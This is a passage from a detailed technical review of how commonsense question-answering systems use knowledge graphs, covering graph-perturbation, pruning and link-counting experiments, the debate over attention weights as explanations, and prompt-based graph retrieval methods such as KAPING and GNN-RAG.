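| Relation replacement | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Rewiring | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| Deletion of all but ten links | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Trained policy | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |

On OpenBookQA, no alteration lowered accuracy by more than one point, or five of the 500 questions. Even with only ten links left in all of ConceptNet, the two systems stayed 4.8 and 5.6 points above BERT-base alone. The facts that the graph supplied at test time therefore did not produce that lead.

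Training may explain part of the lead, since a language model trained with a graph network attached can end up with different parameters from one trained alone. Chance may explain some of the rest. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, RoBERTa-large without a graph had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across training runs on OpenBookQA, so a lead of five points is only about two standard deviations.

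Raman and colleagues also ran three controls that replaced the graph's information with noise. In the first two, they replaced the vector that summarises the subgraph with zeros or with random numbers. In the third, they gave every entity and relation a random vector. On CommonsenseQA the controls scored between 52.5% and 54.0%, about the same as BERT-base alone. On OpenBookQA they beat BERT-base by 2.5 to 4.4 points, which is between about half and three quarters of the apparent gain from the graph.

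Models using the altered graphs all did better than these controls on OpenBookQA, and Raman and colleagues concluded that the altered graphs still held some useful information. This is plausible for the graphs that kept their links, but hard to believe for a graph with ten links, unless the information came from the entity vectors, which deleting links does not remove.

On CommonsenseQA, the simple alterations eliminated the gain from the graph, which had been 3.5 points for RN and 3.8 for MHGRN. With deletion, both systems scored below BERT-base alone. Replacing the relations on 60% of the links was enough to remove MHGRN's gain. According to the paper's abstract, even simple heuristics can preserve performance, as they did on OpenBookQA, but they did not do so on CommonsenseQA. In their 2021 conference slides, Raman and colleagues gave only the OpenBookQA result for question answering and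 concluded that these models do not use graph information in a way that makes sense to humans.

The trained policy kept about half of the gain on CommonsenseQA, with a graph that had almost nothing in common with the real one. Over three runs, its advantage over plain relation replacement was statistically significant. Because the policy was trained using the right answers, its success shows that some senseless graphs help these systems, but most do not, since the simple alterations failed on the same questions.

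A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret than no change. When accuracy on OpenBookQA stays the same after almost every link is removed, the links cannot have mattered much. When accuracy on CommonsenseQA falls, the system may have lost facts it was using, but it may also have received a graph unlike those it was trained on. For example, a network that had only learned to favour options with many "Causes" links to the question would also lose accuracy when the relations were shuffled, even though it never used any particular fact.

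Training the system on false facts from the start avoids this difficulty by letting it get used to them. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) did this with a related family of systems, which feed graph knowledge into a language model during fine-tuning. Across 12 data sets, knowledge that matched the input did no better than random knowledge supplied in both training and testing. In a later experiment with large language models, reported in *Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), even irrelevant information from a graph improved answers to commonsense questions. The paper attributes the improvement to the form of a reasoning process.

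Raman and colleagues reported only total accuracy. A system could get 340 questions right both before and after the graph was altered and still have changed dozens of its answers, so the unchanged totals on OpenBookQA do not show that every answer was independent of the graph.

They repeated the experiment with two systems that recommend music and films, where the graph links each item to facts about it. On the film data, swapping relations, which are the labels on the links, left both systems' scores unchanged to two decimal places, at 96.62 and 97.46 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Deleting nearly all the links lowered the scores to about 90, slightly worse than with no graph, so here the systems relied on the links but not on their labels.

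### People's ratings of the paths

MHGRN's attention weights mark one path as most important for each answer option, and researchers had offered such paths as explanations. Raman and colleagues took 30 test questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and retrieved the top path for each option. Three people rated whether each path made sense (readability) and whether it was relevant to the question and the option (usability). The researchers combined the ratings by majority vote and scaled them from 0 to 1.

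With the real graph, the usability of paths averaged 0.081 on CommonsenseQA and 0.111 on OpenBookQA, and readability was about 0.36 on both. Paths from the trained policy's graph scored slightly higher on usability for CommonsenseQA, at 0.115, and slightly lower for OpenBookQA, at 0.100. Their readability on OpenBookQA also fell to 0.199. One question was about a man who chose not to print his cards because he wanted them to be more personal. The real graph linked "print" to "handwritten" by the relation Antonym, and raters found this path readable and usable. The policy's graph linked the same words by NotDesires, and that path scored zero on both measures.

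The averages look worse than they are because the raters saw a path for every option, and a path to a wrong answer can hardly be relevant to the question. If they had rated every path to a right answer usable and every other path useless, the average would have been 0.20 on CommonsenseQA, which has five options, and 0.25 on OpenBookQA, which has four. The real graph's averages were a little over 40% of those values. The raters also disagreed a good deal, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

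Poor retrieval may also have held the ratings down. Wold, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Text-To-KG Alignment*, note that MHGRN, QA-GNN and GreaseLM all reused KagNet's word matching without major changes, and that the subgraphs it returns contain many irrelevant nodes. If a subgraph contains no sensible path, the attention weights cannot pick one out. The ratings therefore depend on the whole pipeline, and they measure only plausibility, so even a path that every rater liked might have had no influence on the answer.

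### Pruning the graph networks

Wang and colleagues used a pruning method called sparse variational dropout to find out which parts of KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN contributed to their accuracy. The method treats every parameter as a value with some noise around it and trains the network with a penalty that favours more noise. If the noise can be much larger than a parameter's value without hurting accuracy, the network doesn't need that parameter, and the method sets it to zero. All three pruned systems did at least as well as the originals on the in-house CommonsenseQA test, with accuracy going from 69.01% to 70.48% for KagNet, from 71.11% to 72.66% for MHGRN and from 73.41% to 73.57% for QA-GNN.

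In all three systems, almost nothing remained of the layers that process the entities' starting vectors. Those vectors tell the network which concept each node stands for, such as "classroom" or "volcano", so the networks could do without that information. This does not necessarily contradict the result for GreaseLM, whose accuracy fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues gave its entities random starting vectors. Random vectors can be worse than no input because they add noise that the network must learn to ignore.

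Pruning also showed that QA-GNN didn't need its relevance score, although Yasunaga and colleagues had credited it with about one point of accuracy. The layers that compute QA-GNN's attention weights could be pruned to a small fraction of their parameters, and Wang and colleagues suspect that attention may have become nearly a fixed linear function. If so, the weights are a poor basis for explaining the model's answers. The part that resisted pruning was the small network that encodes each link's relation and the types of the nodes at its two ends.

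### A network that counts links

Wang and colleagues built the Graph Soft Counter based on these findings. It assigns each link a number between 0 and 1 using only the relation and the types of the two nodes it connects (context node, question entity, option entity or other). The link from "fox" to "hen house" therefore counts as much as the link from "child" to "classroom" if both are AtLocation links from a question entity to an option entity.

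The counter then adds these numbers up along the graph. Nothing in this step has any parameters to learn:

```
start: every node has the value 0
repeat twice:
    for each link from s into t:   link value = link value + value of s
    for each node t:               value of t = sum of the values of links into t
graph score of the option = value of the context node
```

For example, a graph might have a context node, one question entity and one option entity. The link between context and question could have a value of 0.6, between context and option 0.9, and between question and option 0.8, with each link having the same value in both directions.

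```
Round 1   context  = 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5
          question = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4
          option   = 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7

Round 2   link from question into context = 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0
          link from option into context   = 0.9 + 1.7 = 2.6
          context = 2.0 + 2.6 = 4.6
```

Without the link between question and option, the values after the first round are 1.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the context node ends at 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.0. Removing the link lowers the score by 1.6, twice the link's value, because that value reaches the context node through both ends of the link. Every link has a positive value, so adding one can only raise an option's score. The system adds this graph score to a score that RoBERTa computes from the text and chooses the option with the highest total.

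Wang and colleagues also tried an even plainer version, which fed a small network hand-crafted counts of how often each combination of node types and relation occurred in a subgraph. *Great Truths are Always Simple* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) followed up their work with SAFE, a similar design that counts paths. For every path of up to two hops between question and option, SAFE keeps the relations and node types, discards the entities' names, and learns one value for each kind of path.

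| Graph component | Parameters | CommonsenseQA, in-house test (%) | OpenBookQA, RoBERTa-large (%) | OpenBookQA, AristoRoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.69 | 64.80 | 78.40 |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.11 | 66.85 | 80.60 |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.41 | 67.80 | 82.77 |
| Hand-made count, two hops | – | 74.13 | – | – |
| SAFE | 4,700 | 74.03 | 69.20 | 87.13 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.48 | 70.33 | 86.67 |

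GreaseLM is newer and much more elaborate than the counter, but it scored slightly lower on CommonsenseQA and about two points lower on OpenBookQA.

On CommonsenseQA, the counter's lead over QA-GNN is small enough to call a tie. The counter answered 13 more of the 1,241 in-house questions correctly, and on the official test it scored 76.2% to QA-GNN's 76.1%. Two training runs of the counter both got the right answer on only 69% of the questions, and each run answered about 68 questions correctly that the other missed. The counter's lead is clearer on OpenBookQA with AristoRoBERTa, at about 20 of the 500 questions. A tie is enough for Wang and colleagues' argument, because the counter has about a thousandth of QA-GNN's graph parameters.

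The counter was most accurate when its subgraph held only the entities mentioned in the question and the option. Adding others, up to 256 nodes in all, lowered its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 points. In Feng and colleagues' example of the child at a desk, the node "classroom" was supposed to supply the missing step of reasoning, but the counter would never receive it because the text does not mention it. Even without such steps, the counter matched the larger networks.

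Equal accuracy does not prove that QA-GNN and MHGRN also work by counting, since two systems can reach the same score in different ways. As further evidence, Wang and colleagues compared which questions the systems answered correctly. The counter shared the most right answers with QA-GNN, fewer with MHGRN and the fewest with RoBERTa alone. But QA-GNN was also the most accurate of the three and RoBERTa the least, and a more accurate system tends to share more right answers with any other system. The overlap would therefore probably look much the same whatever method each system used.

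When Jiang and colleagues reduced each entity's vector in QA-GNN to a single number, the graph network's accuracy still improved with training. Removing a large share of the links at random lowered its accuracy considerably. Predictions from the graph network alone were correct on at most 60% of CommonsenseQA's development questions, compared with at least 70% for the language model alone.

The counts may also reconcile the two groups' results. If the network learns a weight for each type of link, swapping relations would scramble the weights and lower accuracy, as happened on CommonsenseQA. A false relation with a similar weight would do no harm, and the trained policy could have found such relations. This is a conjecture, because Wang and colleagues did not test their counter with Raman and colleagues' alterations.

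### Reading the counter's numbers

Wang and colleagues described their counter as highly interpretable because anyone can print the value of every link and trace how an option got its score. But the values they published are odd reasons for choosing an answer. Of the 30 types of link with the highest values, 20 join two question entities, including all of the top nine. The highest value, 0.96, is for the inverse of "desires". Links between question entities appear in every option's subgraph, so they add about the same amount to each score and can do little to distinguish right options from wrong ones. The highest value for a link between question and option is 0.31, for the relation "is".

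The AtLocation relation between question and option is not on the list, although Talmor and colleagues generated 47% of CommonsenseQA's questions from it. The way they built the test explains why such a link would be of little use to a system.

### CommonsenseQA and ConceptNet

Talmor and colleagues gave four of the five options the same relation to the question's main concept because, they wrote, random wrong options would be too easy to eliminate from surface clues. One question asks where along a river a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. An AtLocation link from "river" cannot distinguish the first three, but the question also mentions water, which presumably has closer connections to "waterfall" than to "bridge". Counting links would detect this difference without any understanding of cups or sunny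 days.

A network could gain accuracy by rejecting the option that a crowd worker made up, which may have no link to the main concept. RoBERTa-large alone missed 31.3% of the in-house test questions. If its errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options, it chose the worker's option on about 7.8% of all questions. If the graph always let the system reject that option, and its next choice was right half the time, accuracy would rise by 3.9 points. QA-GNN's entire gain over RoBERTa-large was 4.7 points. This rough estimate shows only that the effect could be large, because neither group measured how often this happens.

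Raman and colleagues mentioned CommonsenseQA's origin in ConceptNet only to explain a difference in readability ratings. The trained policy's false paths were rated almost as readable as real ones on CommonsenseQA, but much less readable on OpenBookQA. The researchers suggested that any piece of ConceptNet, even an altered one, is likely to share words with a question that came from ConceptNet.

The origin of CommonsenseQA cannot fully explain the counter's gains. The counter also added 5.5 points to RoBERTa-large and 8.3 to AristoRoBERTa on OpenBookQA, whose questions started from a list of science facts. ConceptNet does not connect CommonsenseQA's questions and options much more densely than those of SocialIQA, a test about social situations. *CSKG* (2020), which merges ConceptNet with other commonsense graphs, counts about 8.1 ConceptNet triples between question and answer words for each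 CommonsenseQA training question and 3.8 for SocialIQA. CommonsenseQA has five options per question and SocialIQA three, so the averages per option are about 1.6 and 1.3.

ConceptNet's relation labels and specific facts may matter less than which words are related. In *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet*, Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2021) tested a graph built from a psychological experiment where more than 90,000 people responded to cue words with whatever came to mind, such as "hike" or "trail" for "camping". Its links have no named relations, and only 15% of them also appear in ConceptNet. On three commonsense tests, it performed about as well as ConceptNet. This fits the idea that the graph provides a measure of how closely the question and each option are related.

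Such a measure should be easy to learn from few examples, and Jiang and colleagues found that it was. With a tenth of the CommonsenseQA training questions, their path counter reached 56.5%, compared with 42.8% for RoBERTa-large alone and 37.8% for QA-GNN. They also ran both systems on three tests that did not come from ConceptNet, and the gains over RoBERTa-large were mostly smaller there. The path counter gained 0.6 points on SocialIQA, 1.9 on PIQA (questions about physical objects) and 4.0 on CoPA (questions about cause and effect), compared with 5.3 on CommonsenseQA. QA-GNN scored 0.15 points below RoBERTa-large on SocialIQA, 0.7 above it on PIQA and 0.8 above it on CoPA.

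## Whether attention over the graph explains the answer, 2022–2024

Yasunaga and colleagues had presented the links with the highest attention weights as QA-GNN's reasoning, such as the chain from "elevator" and "basement" through "building" to "office building". Such a chain explains the answer only if the weights show which parts of the graph the graph network relied on and the graph network contributed substantially to the answer. Researchers had debated the first condition since 2019, mostly for networks that read plain text. In 2022 Aglionby and Teufel questioned the second, arguing that the language model contributed so much to the answers that no explanation drawn from the graph network could be highly faithful.

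### Attention weights as explanations

Jain and Wallace (2019, *Attention is not Explanation*) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then use attention weights to combine the results into a prediction. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should give a different prediction. Neither was consistently true. One such measure, the gradient, estimates how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly. On the text-classification tasks, its average rank correlation with the attention weights was between 0.08 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement.

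In one example, a network classified a film review as negative, and its attention weights were highest on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that was highest on "was" and gave essentially the same prediction, though the two words can't both have been mainly responsible for it.

The correlation was much higher, between 0.65 and 0.81, in simpler networks that process each word separately. Jain and Wallace suggested that recurrent networks mix information between words, so the weight on a position is no longer a weight on the word there. QA-GNN mixes information similarly. After a few layers, its vector for "building" contains information from "elevator", "basement" and the question text, so a high weight on that node need not mean that the concept of a building mattered.

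Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights by hand, one text at a time, although in a real network a trained component computes them. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. As a fairer test, they trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while using different weights. This worked on all four datasets, but the new weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

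Wiegreffe and Pinter then fed various weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. The original weights therefore hold information about which words matter, even though another network can reach the same predictions without them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can give plausible explanations, but that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

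They also proposed a quick check, which is to give every word the same weight and see whether accuracy falls. On two sets of news texts it barely fell, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". By this rule, the pruning experiments of Wang and colleagues are evidence against reading QA-GNN's weights as reasons, because QA-GNN kept its accuracy after they removed most of the parameters that compute those weights.

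The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the debate over whether attention explains a model's output is unlikely to end soon. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes setting the debate aside and using saliency methods to find out which inputs mattered, since they are designed for that purpose. These methods estimate how much each part of the input influenced the output, for instance by deleting the part and measuring the change.

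### Teaching a system which facts help

In *SalKG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied saliency methods to knowledge graphs to raise accuracy. They pointed out that systems such as MHGRN always use the graph, even for questions where it doesn't help, and that training gives the attention mechanism no signal about which facts are useful.

Chan and colleagues computed two kinds of labels from the training questions. A graph-level label compares a system that has the graph with one that doesn't. If the graph raises the probability of the right option from, say, 0.50 to 0.60, the label marks the graph as useful for that option. A node-level label measures how far the probability of the right option falls when one node, or one path in path-based systems, is removed. They then trained new systems to predict these labels and weight the graph accordingly.

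The table gives accuracy on the in-house CommonsenseQA test with RoBERTa-large. RN is the Relation Network that Raman and colleagues also tested.

| Version | MHGRN (%) | RN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 69.65 | 69.65 |
| Ordinary system with graph | 73.14 | 71.37 |
| Graph-level labels | 73.64 | 73.11 |
| Node-level or path-level labels | 70.00 | 71.64 |
| Randomly chosen nodes or paths | 73.09 | 69.08 |
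| Both kinds of labels | 73.37 | 74.13 |

The largest gain was 2.76 points, for RN with both kinds of labels. For MHGRN, the node-level labels did worse than labels placed at random. Chan and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, because node-level training pushes the system to attend to particular nodes even on questions where the graph doesn't help.

These labels are computed from the right answers and describe what a system should use. They don't explain the answers it gives, and Chan and colleagues did not claim that they do. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using right answers to judge faithfulness at all, because an explanation must also account for a system's mistakes.

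### What a graph explanation leaves out

Aglionby and Teufel's argument would hold even if attention weights perfectly reflected the graph network's computation. In QA-GNN, the language model's text vector goes directly to the last step. RoBERTa-large can answer more than two thirds of the CommonsenseQA questions without a graph, so its vector almost certainly carries facts that bear on the answer. An explanation made of graph links cannot include those facts, so it is incomplete however someone extracts it.

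The argument also applies to KagNet and MHGRN, since both pass the text vector to the final step. Aglionby and Teufel expected GreaseLM to be harder to explain because it mixes text and graph more thoroughly.

An incomplete explanation can still be accurate about the part it covers. What it leaves out would matter little if the graph supplied most of the reasons, so Aglionby and Teufel set out to measure how much the graph network contributes to the answers.

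### Shuffled graphs

Researchers gave each question a subgraph retrieved for a different question, so a question about glue sticks might come with facts about rivers. If the graph network did most of the reasoning, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on OpenBookQA (the paper gives 25% for both). They trained every version with ten random seeds, using RoBERTa-large, and reported the mean accuracy.

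| System | CommonsenseQA, real graphs (%) | CommonsenseQA, shuffled (%) | OpenBookQA, real graphs (%) | OpenBookQA, shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 70.26 | 69.72 | 62.98 | 65.24 |
| MHGRN | 69.71 | 69.07 | 65.98 | 65.50 |
| QA-GNN, no text vector in last step | 64.68 | 60.68 | 52.36 | 53.66 |
| MHGRN, no text vector in last step | 24.66 | 19.64 | 42.56 | 31.96 |
| QA-GNN, text encoder also frozen | 30.46 | 19.50 | 40.70 | 25.26 |
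| MHGRN, text encoder also frozen | 24.45 | 19.76 | 41.04 | 36.00 |

Irrelevant graphs made no significant difference to the unmodified systems' scores on either test set. QA-GNN scored higher on OpenBookQA with shuffled graphs, but the gap is smaller than the variation between its own runs. On CommonsenseQA, the variation between runs could have hidden a true gain of about one point from the real graph, but not a gain near the 4.7 points that Yasunaga and colleagues reported. QA-GNN's score with real graphs was also about three points below their published 73.41%.

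Aglionby and Teufel retrained the systems for each condition, so the systems they tested on shuffled graphs had also been trained on shuffled graphs. This avoids the problem with the experiments of Raman and colleagues, who altered the graphs only after training.

But retraining a system on irrelevant graphs encourages it to rely on the text. The retrained system's good score therefore shows that the real graph was dispensable, but not that the system trained on real graphs ignored them. Raman and colleagues had eliminated an already trained MHGRN's gain on CommonsenseQA by altering its graph. Both findings fit a system that uses the graph when it has one but could have done almost as well without it. Researchers would need a perturbation test on the trained system to tie a particular answer to a particular chain of links.

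### Making the graph matter, and the cost

Aglionby and Teufel tried two repairs. The first removed the text vector from the last step. In MHGRN, the text could then influence the answer only by setting weights on paths through the graph. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 69.71% to 24.66%, not far above guessing.

QA-GNN fell much less and still scored 60.68% with irrelevant graphs. Its context node starts as the language model's vector for the question and option, so the text encoder can compute an answer and pass it through the graph network, whatever the graph contains. A link from the context node with a high attention weight may therefore be passing on an answer that the language model had already computed.

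They then also froze the text encoder, RoBERTa-large, before any training on the questions, when its vectors alone give accuracy just above chance. QA-GNN now depended on the graph. Using real graphs instead of shuffled ones raised its accuracy by 11 points on CommonsenseQA, from 19.50% to 30.46%, and by 15 points on OpenBookQA, from 25.26% to 40.70%. Even with real graphs, though, it scored about 40 points lower than the unmodified system on CommonsenseQA and 22 points lower on OpenBookQA.

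The frozen encoder probably makes the graph look less useful than it could be. The graph network depends on the encoder's representation of the question, and a frozen encoder represents the question poorly for this task. The low scores may reflect this as well as missing facts.

Aglionby and Teufel suspected that poor subgraphs caused some of the loss. They wrote that the subgraphs seemed better suited to CommonsenseQA than to OpenBookQA, but in their results, with both repairs in place, each system beat guessing by more on OpenBookQA. This may be because of how Talmor and colleagues built CommonsenseQA from ConceptNet.

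They acknowledged that shuffling is only a proxy for faithfulness and might make conclusions too strong or too weak, that they had tested two systems of one type, and that accuracy dropped substantially. They did not test whether attention weights faithfully describe the graph network itself, and recommended extraction methods designed for faithfulness, such as GraphMask, instead of attention weights. For future systems they favoured MHGRN's arrangement, which uses the text only to judge which facts are relevant, but wrote that how to do this with reasonable accuracy was an open question.

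### Training the graph network to agree with the full system

In *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, Zhai, Zubiaga and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid that drawback. They accepted that the graph network in these systems has little influence on the answer, so they kept the text encoder and trained the graph network to reach the same answers as the full system.

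They measure success with a score called LM-KG Fidelity. They take a trained system, cut the language model out of the part that combines text and graph, and run the questions again without further training. The score is the share of questions on which the full system and the cut-down one choose the same option:

```
LM-KG Fidelity = (number of questions where both choose the same option) / N
```

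`N` is the number of questions. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend on the right answers, so it follows Jacovi and Goldberg's advice on that point.

Their training method, LKDA (LM-KG Distribution-aware Alignment), adds a second term to the usual training objective:

```
A          = average of P_full and P_cut
divergence = ½ KL(P_full ‖ A) + ½ KL(P_cut ‖ A)
objective  = usual error on the right answers + λ × divergence
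```

`P_full` and `P_cut` are the probabilities the two versions give to the options, and `KL` is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The formula weights the two versions equally. The number `λ` sets how much agreement between them matters relative to getting the answers right.

Suppose the full system gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the cut-down version gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the divergence is about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. The two versions choose different options, so this question does not count toward LM-KG Fidelity. Training lowers the divergence until the two versions choose the same option for most questions.

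The table shows test results before and after LKDA, in percent.

| System | CommonsenseQA, fidelity | CommonsenseQA, accuracy | OpenBookQA, fidelity | OpenBookQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 39.8 → 98.7 | 73.3 → 73.4 | 45.5 → 98.0 | 70.4 → 80.0 |
| GreaseLM | 40.7 → 98.0 | 74.2 → 74.2 | 62.7 → 99.6 | 71.6 → 82.4 |
| MHGRN | 51.0 → 95.0 | 71.1 → 71.2 | 73.0 → 97.4 | 67.4 → 66.6 |

Zhai and colleagues give QA-GNN's starting fidelity on CommonsenseQA as 75.7% in their text and 39.8% in their table. The table's figure fits the 58.9-point rise they report. For comparison, the table also includes eight figures for Aglionby and Teufel's systems with frozen text encoders. Six of them match accuracies that Aglionby and Teufel had published, so the eight figures don't appear to be agreement rates and the comparison means little.

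Accuracy on CommonsenseQA hardly changed. On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN answered 48 more of the 500 questions correctly and GreaseLM 54 more, while MHGRN answered four fewer. Zhai and colleagues attributed the gains to better use of the graph. These gains are surprisingly large for a change in the training objective alone, and they bring QA-GNN close to the 82.8% it had reached with AristoRoBERTa and added science facts.

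### Agreement and faithfulness

LKDA trains the two versions to agree and then measures whether they agree, so a fidelity of 98% mainly shows that the training worked, not why they agree. The graph network could learn to imitate the language model's choices by a crude method, such as counting links, while the full system still took its answers from the text. A path drawn from the graph network would then explain how the network imitates those choices, not how the full system reached its answers.

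Agreement amounts to faithfulness only under what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Zhai and colleagues do not accept this assumption, warning that the same outcome can have different causes. They cite Wang and colleagues' link counter, which scores well without using the nodes' meanings.

If the cut-down system gives almost the same answers as the full one, developers could use it instead. The incompleteness argument would then no longer apply, because no text vector would bypass the graph.

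This works only if the cut keeps the language model's conclusions out of the graph network, which is doubtful. Zhai and colleagues left the node features in place, and their appendix says these come from the question and option after RoBERTa-large has processed them. If so, the language model's answer could still reach the graph network through the nodes, much as it did in QA-GNN when Aglionby and Teufel removed only the last-step vector. Zhai and colleagues could have tested this by shuffling the graphs of the LKDA-trained systems, but they did not.

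They tested the attention weights with a fidelity–sparsity curve, removing growing shares of the node features in the last graph layer and plotting accuracy against the share removed. If the weights pick out the nodes that matter, removing the most heavily weighted nodes first should lower accuracy fastest.

Removing a tenth of the features barely changed the original QA-GNN's accuracy but lowered the LKDA version's by about ten points. This shows that the LKDA version depends more on its graph layer, but it doesn't show which nodes matter. Removing the LKDA version's nodes by attention weight lowered its accuracy faster than removing them at random, so the weights carry some information about which nodes that system relies on. The curves cover only QA-GNN and GreaseLM on CommonsenseQA, and they test single nodes in one layer. They don't test whether the links in a chain, such as the one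 from "elevator" to "office building", matter in that order.

### Faithful explanations compared with people's

Later work compared faithful explanations with the ones people give. *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering*, a 2025 Cambridge doctoral thesis supervised by Teufel, first reports the same finding that two existing systems give largely unfaithful explanations. It then improves the subgraphs with a method that favours facts found in the explanations of similar questions, producing graphs with up to 39% higher accuracy than the standard method. The thesis also introduces a cleaner graph of school science facts, with 14,000 links and explanations for 1,778 questions.

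People built minimal explanations for science questions by choosing the facts they thought necessary. Faithful explanations from two models differed greatly from these, with an average normalised graph edit distance of 0.81, where 0 means identical graphs. These people agreed only modestly on which facts were necessary (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of that distance may arise because there is no single right explanation.

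## Facts placed in the prompt and queries run on the graph, 2023–2026

QA-GNN, GreaseLM and similar models had to be trained separately for each test set, because they represented the graph only as vectors that the rest of the network had to learn to use. Large language models such as GPT-3 removed this need because they can use facts written in the prompt, the text that contains their instructions and question. A program can write triples as text and put them above the question without changing the model. This also works with models offered only as an online service, whose parameters outsiders cannot adjust.

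The general technique, retrieval-augmented generation, first used passages from documents. When it uses a graph, users see the facts that went into the prompt as the explanation, because there are no longer attention weights over nodes to show. The test questions also changed from multiple choice to open questions, such as those in WebQSP and CWQ.

### KAPING

Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, presented KAPING, a method with no training at all. It has four steps:

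1. Find the question's entities in the graph.
2. Fetch every triple that contains one of them.
3. Turn the question and each triple into vectors with a ready-made network that gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors, and keep the ten triples closest to the question.
4. Write those triples above the question and send the whole text to the language model.

The third step is necessary because popular entities have so many triples. For 27% of WebQSP questions, the second step returns more than 1,000. With KAPING's instruction and three facts in place of ten, a complete prompt looks like this:

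```
Below are facts in the form of the triple meaningful to answer the question.
(Australia, continent, Oceania)
(Australia, capital, Canberra)
(Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese)
Question: Who is the prime minister of Australia?
Answer:
```

When Baek and colleagues asked GPT-3 where the musician Alex Chilton died, it invented a car accident in 1979. When they added triples retrieved from a knowledge graph to the prompt, it correctly answered New Orleans. They then changed the place in the triples to Los Angeles, and GPT-3 answered Los Angeles. This was an easy case, since GPT-3 apparently had no correct memory that would conflict with the altered fact.

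The table shows results on WebQSP questions with facts from Wikidata. A response counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer. The random facts are ten triples drawn from those attached to the question's entities, so some contain the answer by chance.

| Model | No facts (%) | Random facts (%) | KAPING (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 23.9 | 37.2 | 49.5 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 32.4 | 38.3 | 51.6 |
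| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 48.5 | 52.1 | 60.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 67.6 | 60.6 | 69.6 |
| Average of all 11 models tested | 32.9 | 38.3 | 50.7 |

The average gain of 17.8 points comes mostly from small models. The largest GPT-3 gained 2.0 points here and 0.5 on Mintaka, a newer test with more complex questions, and random facts lowered its accuracy. All of these models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern fits the idea that retrieved facts help most when the model learned little about the subject in training.

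KAPING fetches only triples that contain an entity from the question. For a question about the prime minister of the country whose capital is Canberra, it would find (Canberra, capital of, Australia) but not (Australia, prime minister, Albanese), which is two hops away. When it fetched triples up to two hops away, they included an answer for 62% of Mintaka questions, up from 40% with one hop. But the ten triples most similar to the question hardly improved, including an answer 26.7% of the time compared with 25.4% for one hop.

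Baek and colleagues also took the question's entities from the labels in the test sets. When they instead used a program to find the entities in Mintaka's questions, the share of questions with an answer within reach fell from 40% to 22%. *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (Linders and Tomczak, 2025) kept KAPING's design but had the model first split long questions into simpler ones. Accuracy rose on multi-hop questions and fell slightly on one-hop questions.

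### Retrievers that learn which facts to fetch

Other researchers went back to training, but mainly for the retriever, which picks the facts. Sen, Mavadia and Saffari (2023), in *Knowledge Graph-augmented Language Models for Complex Question Answering*, trained a network called Rigel to predict which relations to follow from the question's entities, for up to two hops. They put the ten highest-weighted triples from each hop into the prompt. Adding a language model did not always improve accuracy. On LC-QuAD, a set of machine-generated questions, Rigel alone answered 27.9% correctly, and none of seven language models given its facts exceeded 22.8%.

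Mavromatis and Karypis (2024), in *GNN-RAG*, used a graph neural network as the retriever. It runs three layers of message passing over a subgraph around the question's entities, and each message counts for more when its relation matches the question. The network then gives every node a probability of being an answer, which it learns from pairs of questions and answers without any annotated paths. A program takes the most probable nodes and writes out the shortest path to each one from the question's entities:

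```
Canberra → capital of → Australia → prime minister → Anthony Albanese
```

A language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, reads these paths and lists its answers. Every path ends at one of the graph network's candidate answers, so the language model could do well just by copying the right ones.

Adding the language model to the graph network raised F1 from 47.8 to 59.4 on CWQ, but only from 70.9 to 71.3 on WebQSP. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. Given no facts, the same language model scored 33.8 on CWQ and 49.7 on WebQSP.

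Li, Miao and Li (2024), in *Simple Is Effective*, gave up paths and scored each triple separately. Their system, SubgraphRAG, uses a small network that can process thousands of triples in parallel:

```
p(triple is relevant) = MLP( z_question, z_subject, z_relation, z_object,
                             d_subject, d_object )
```

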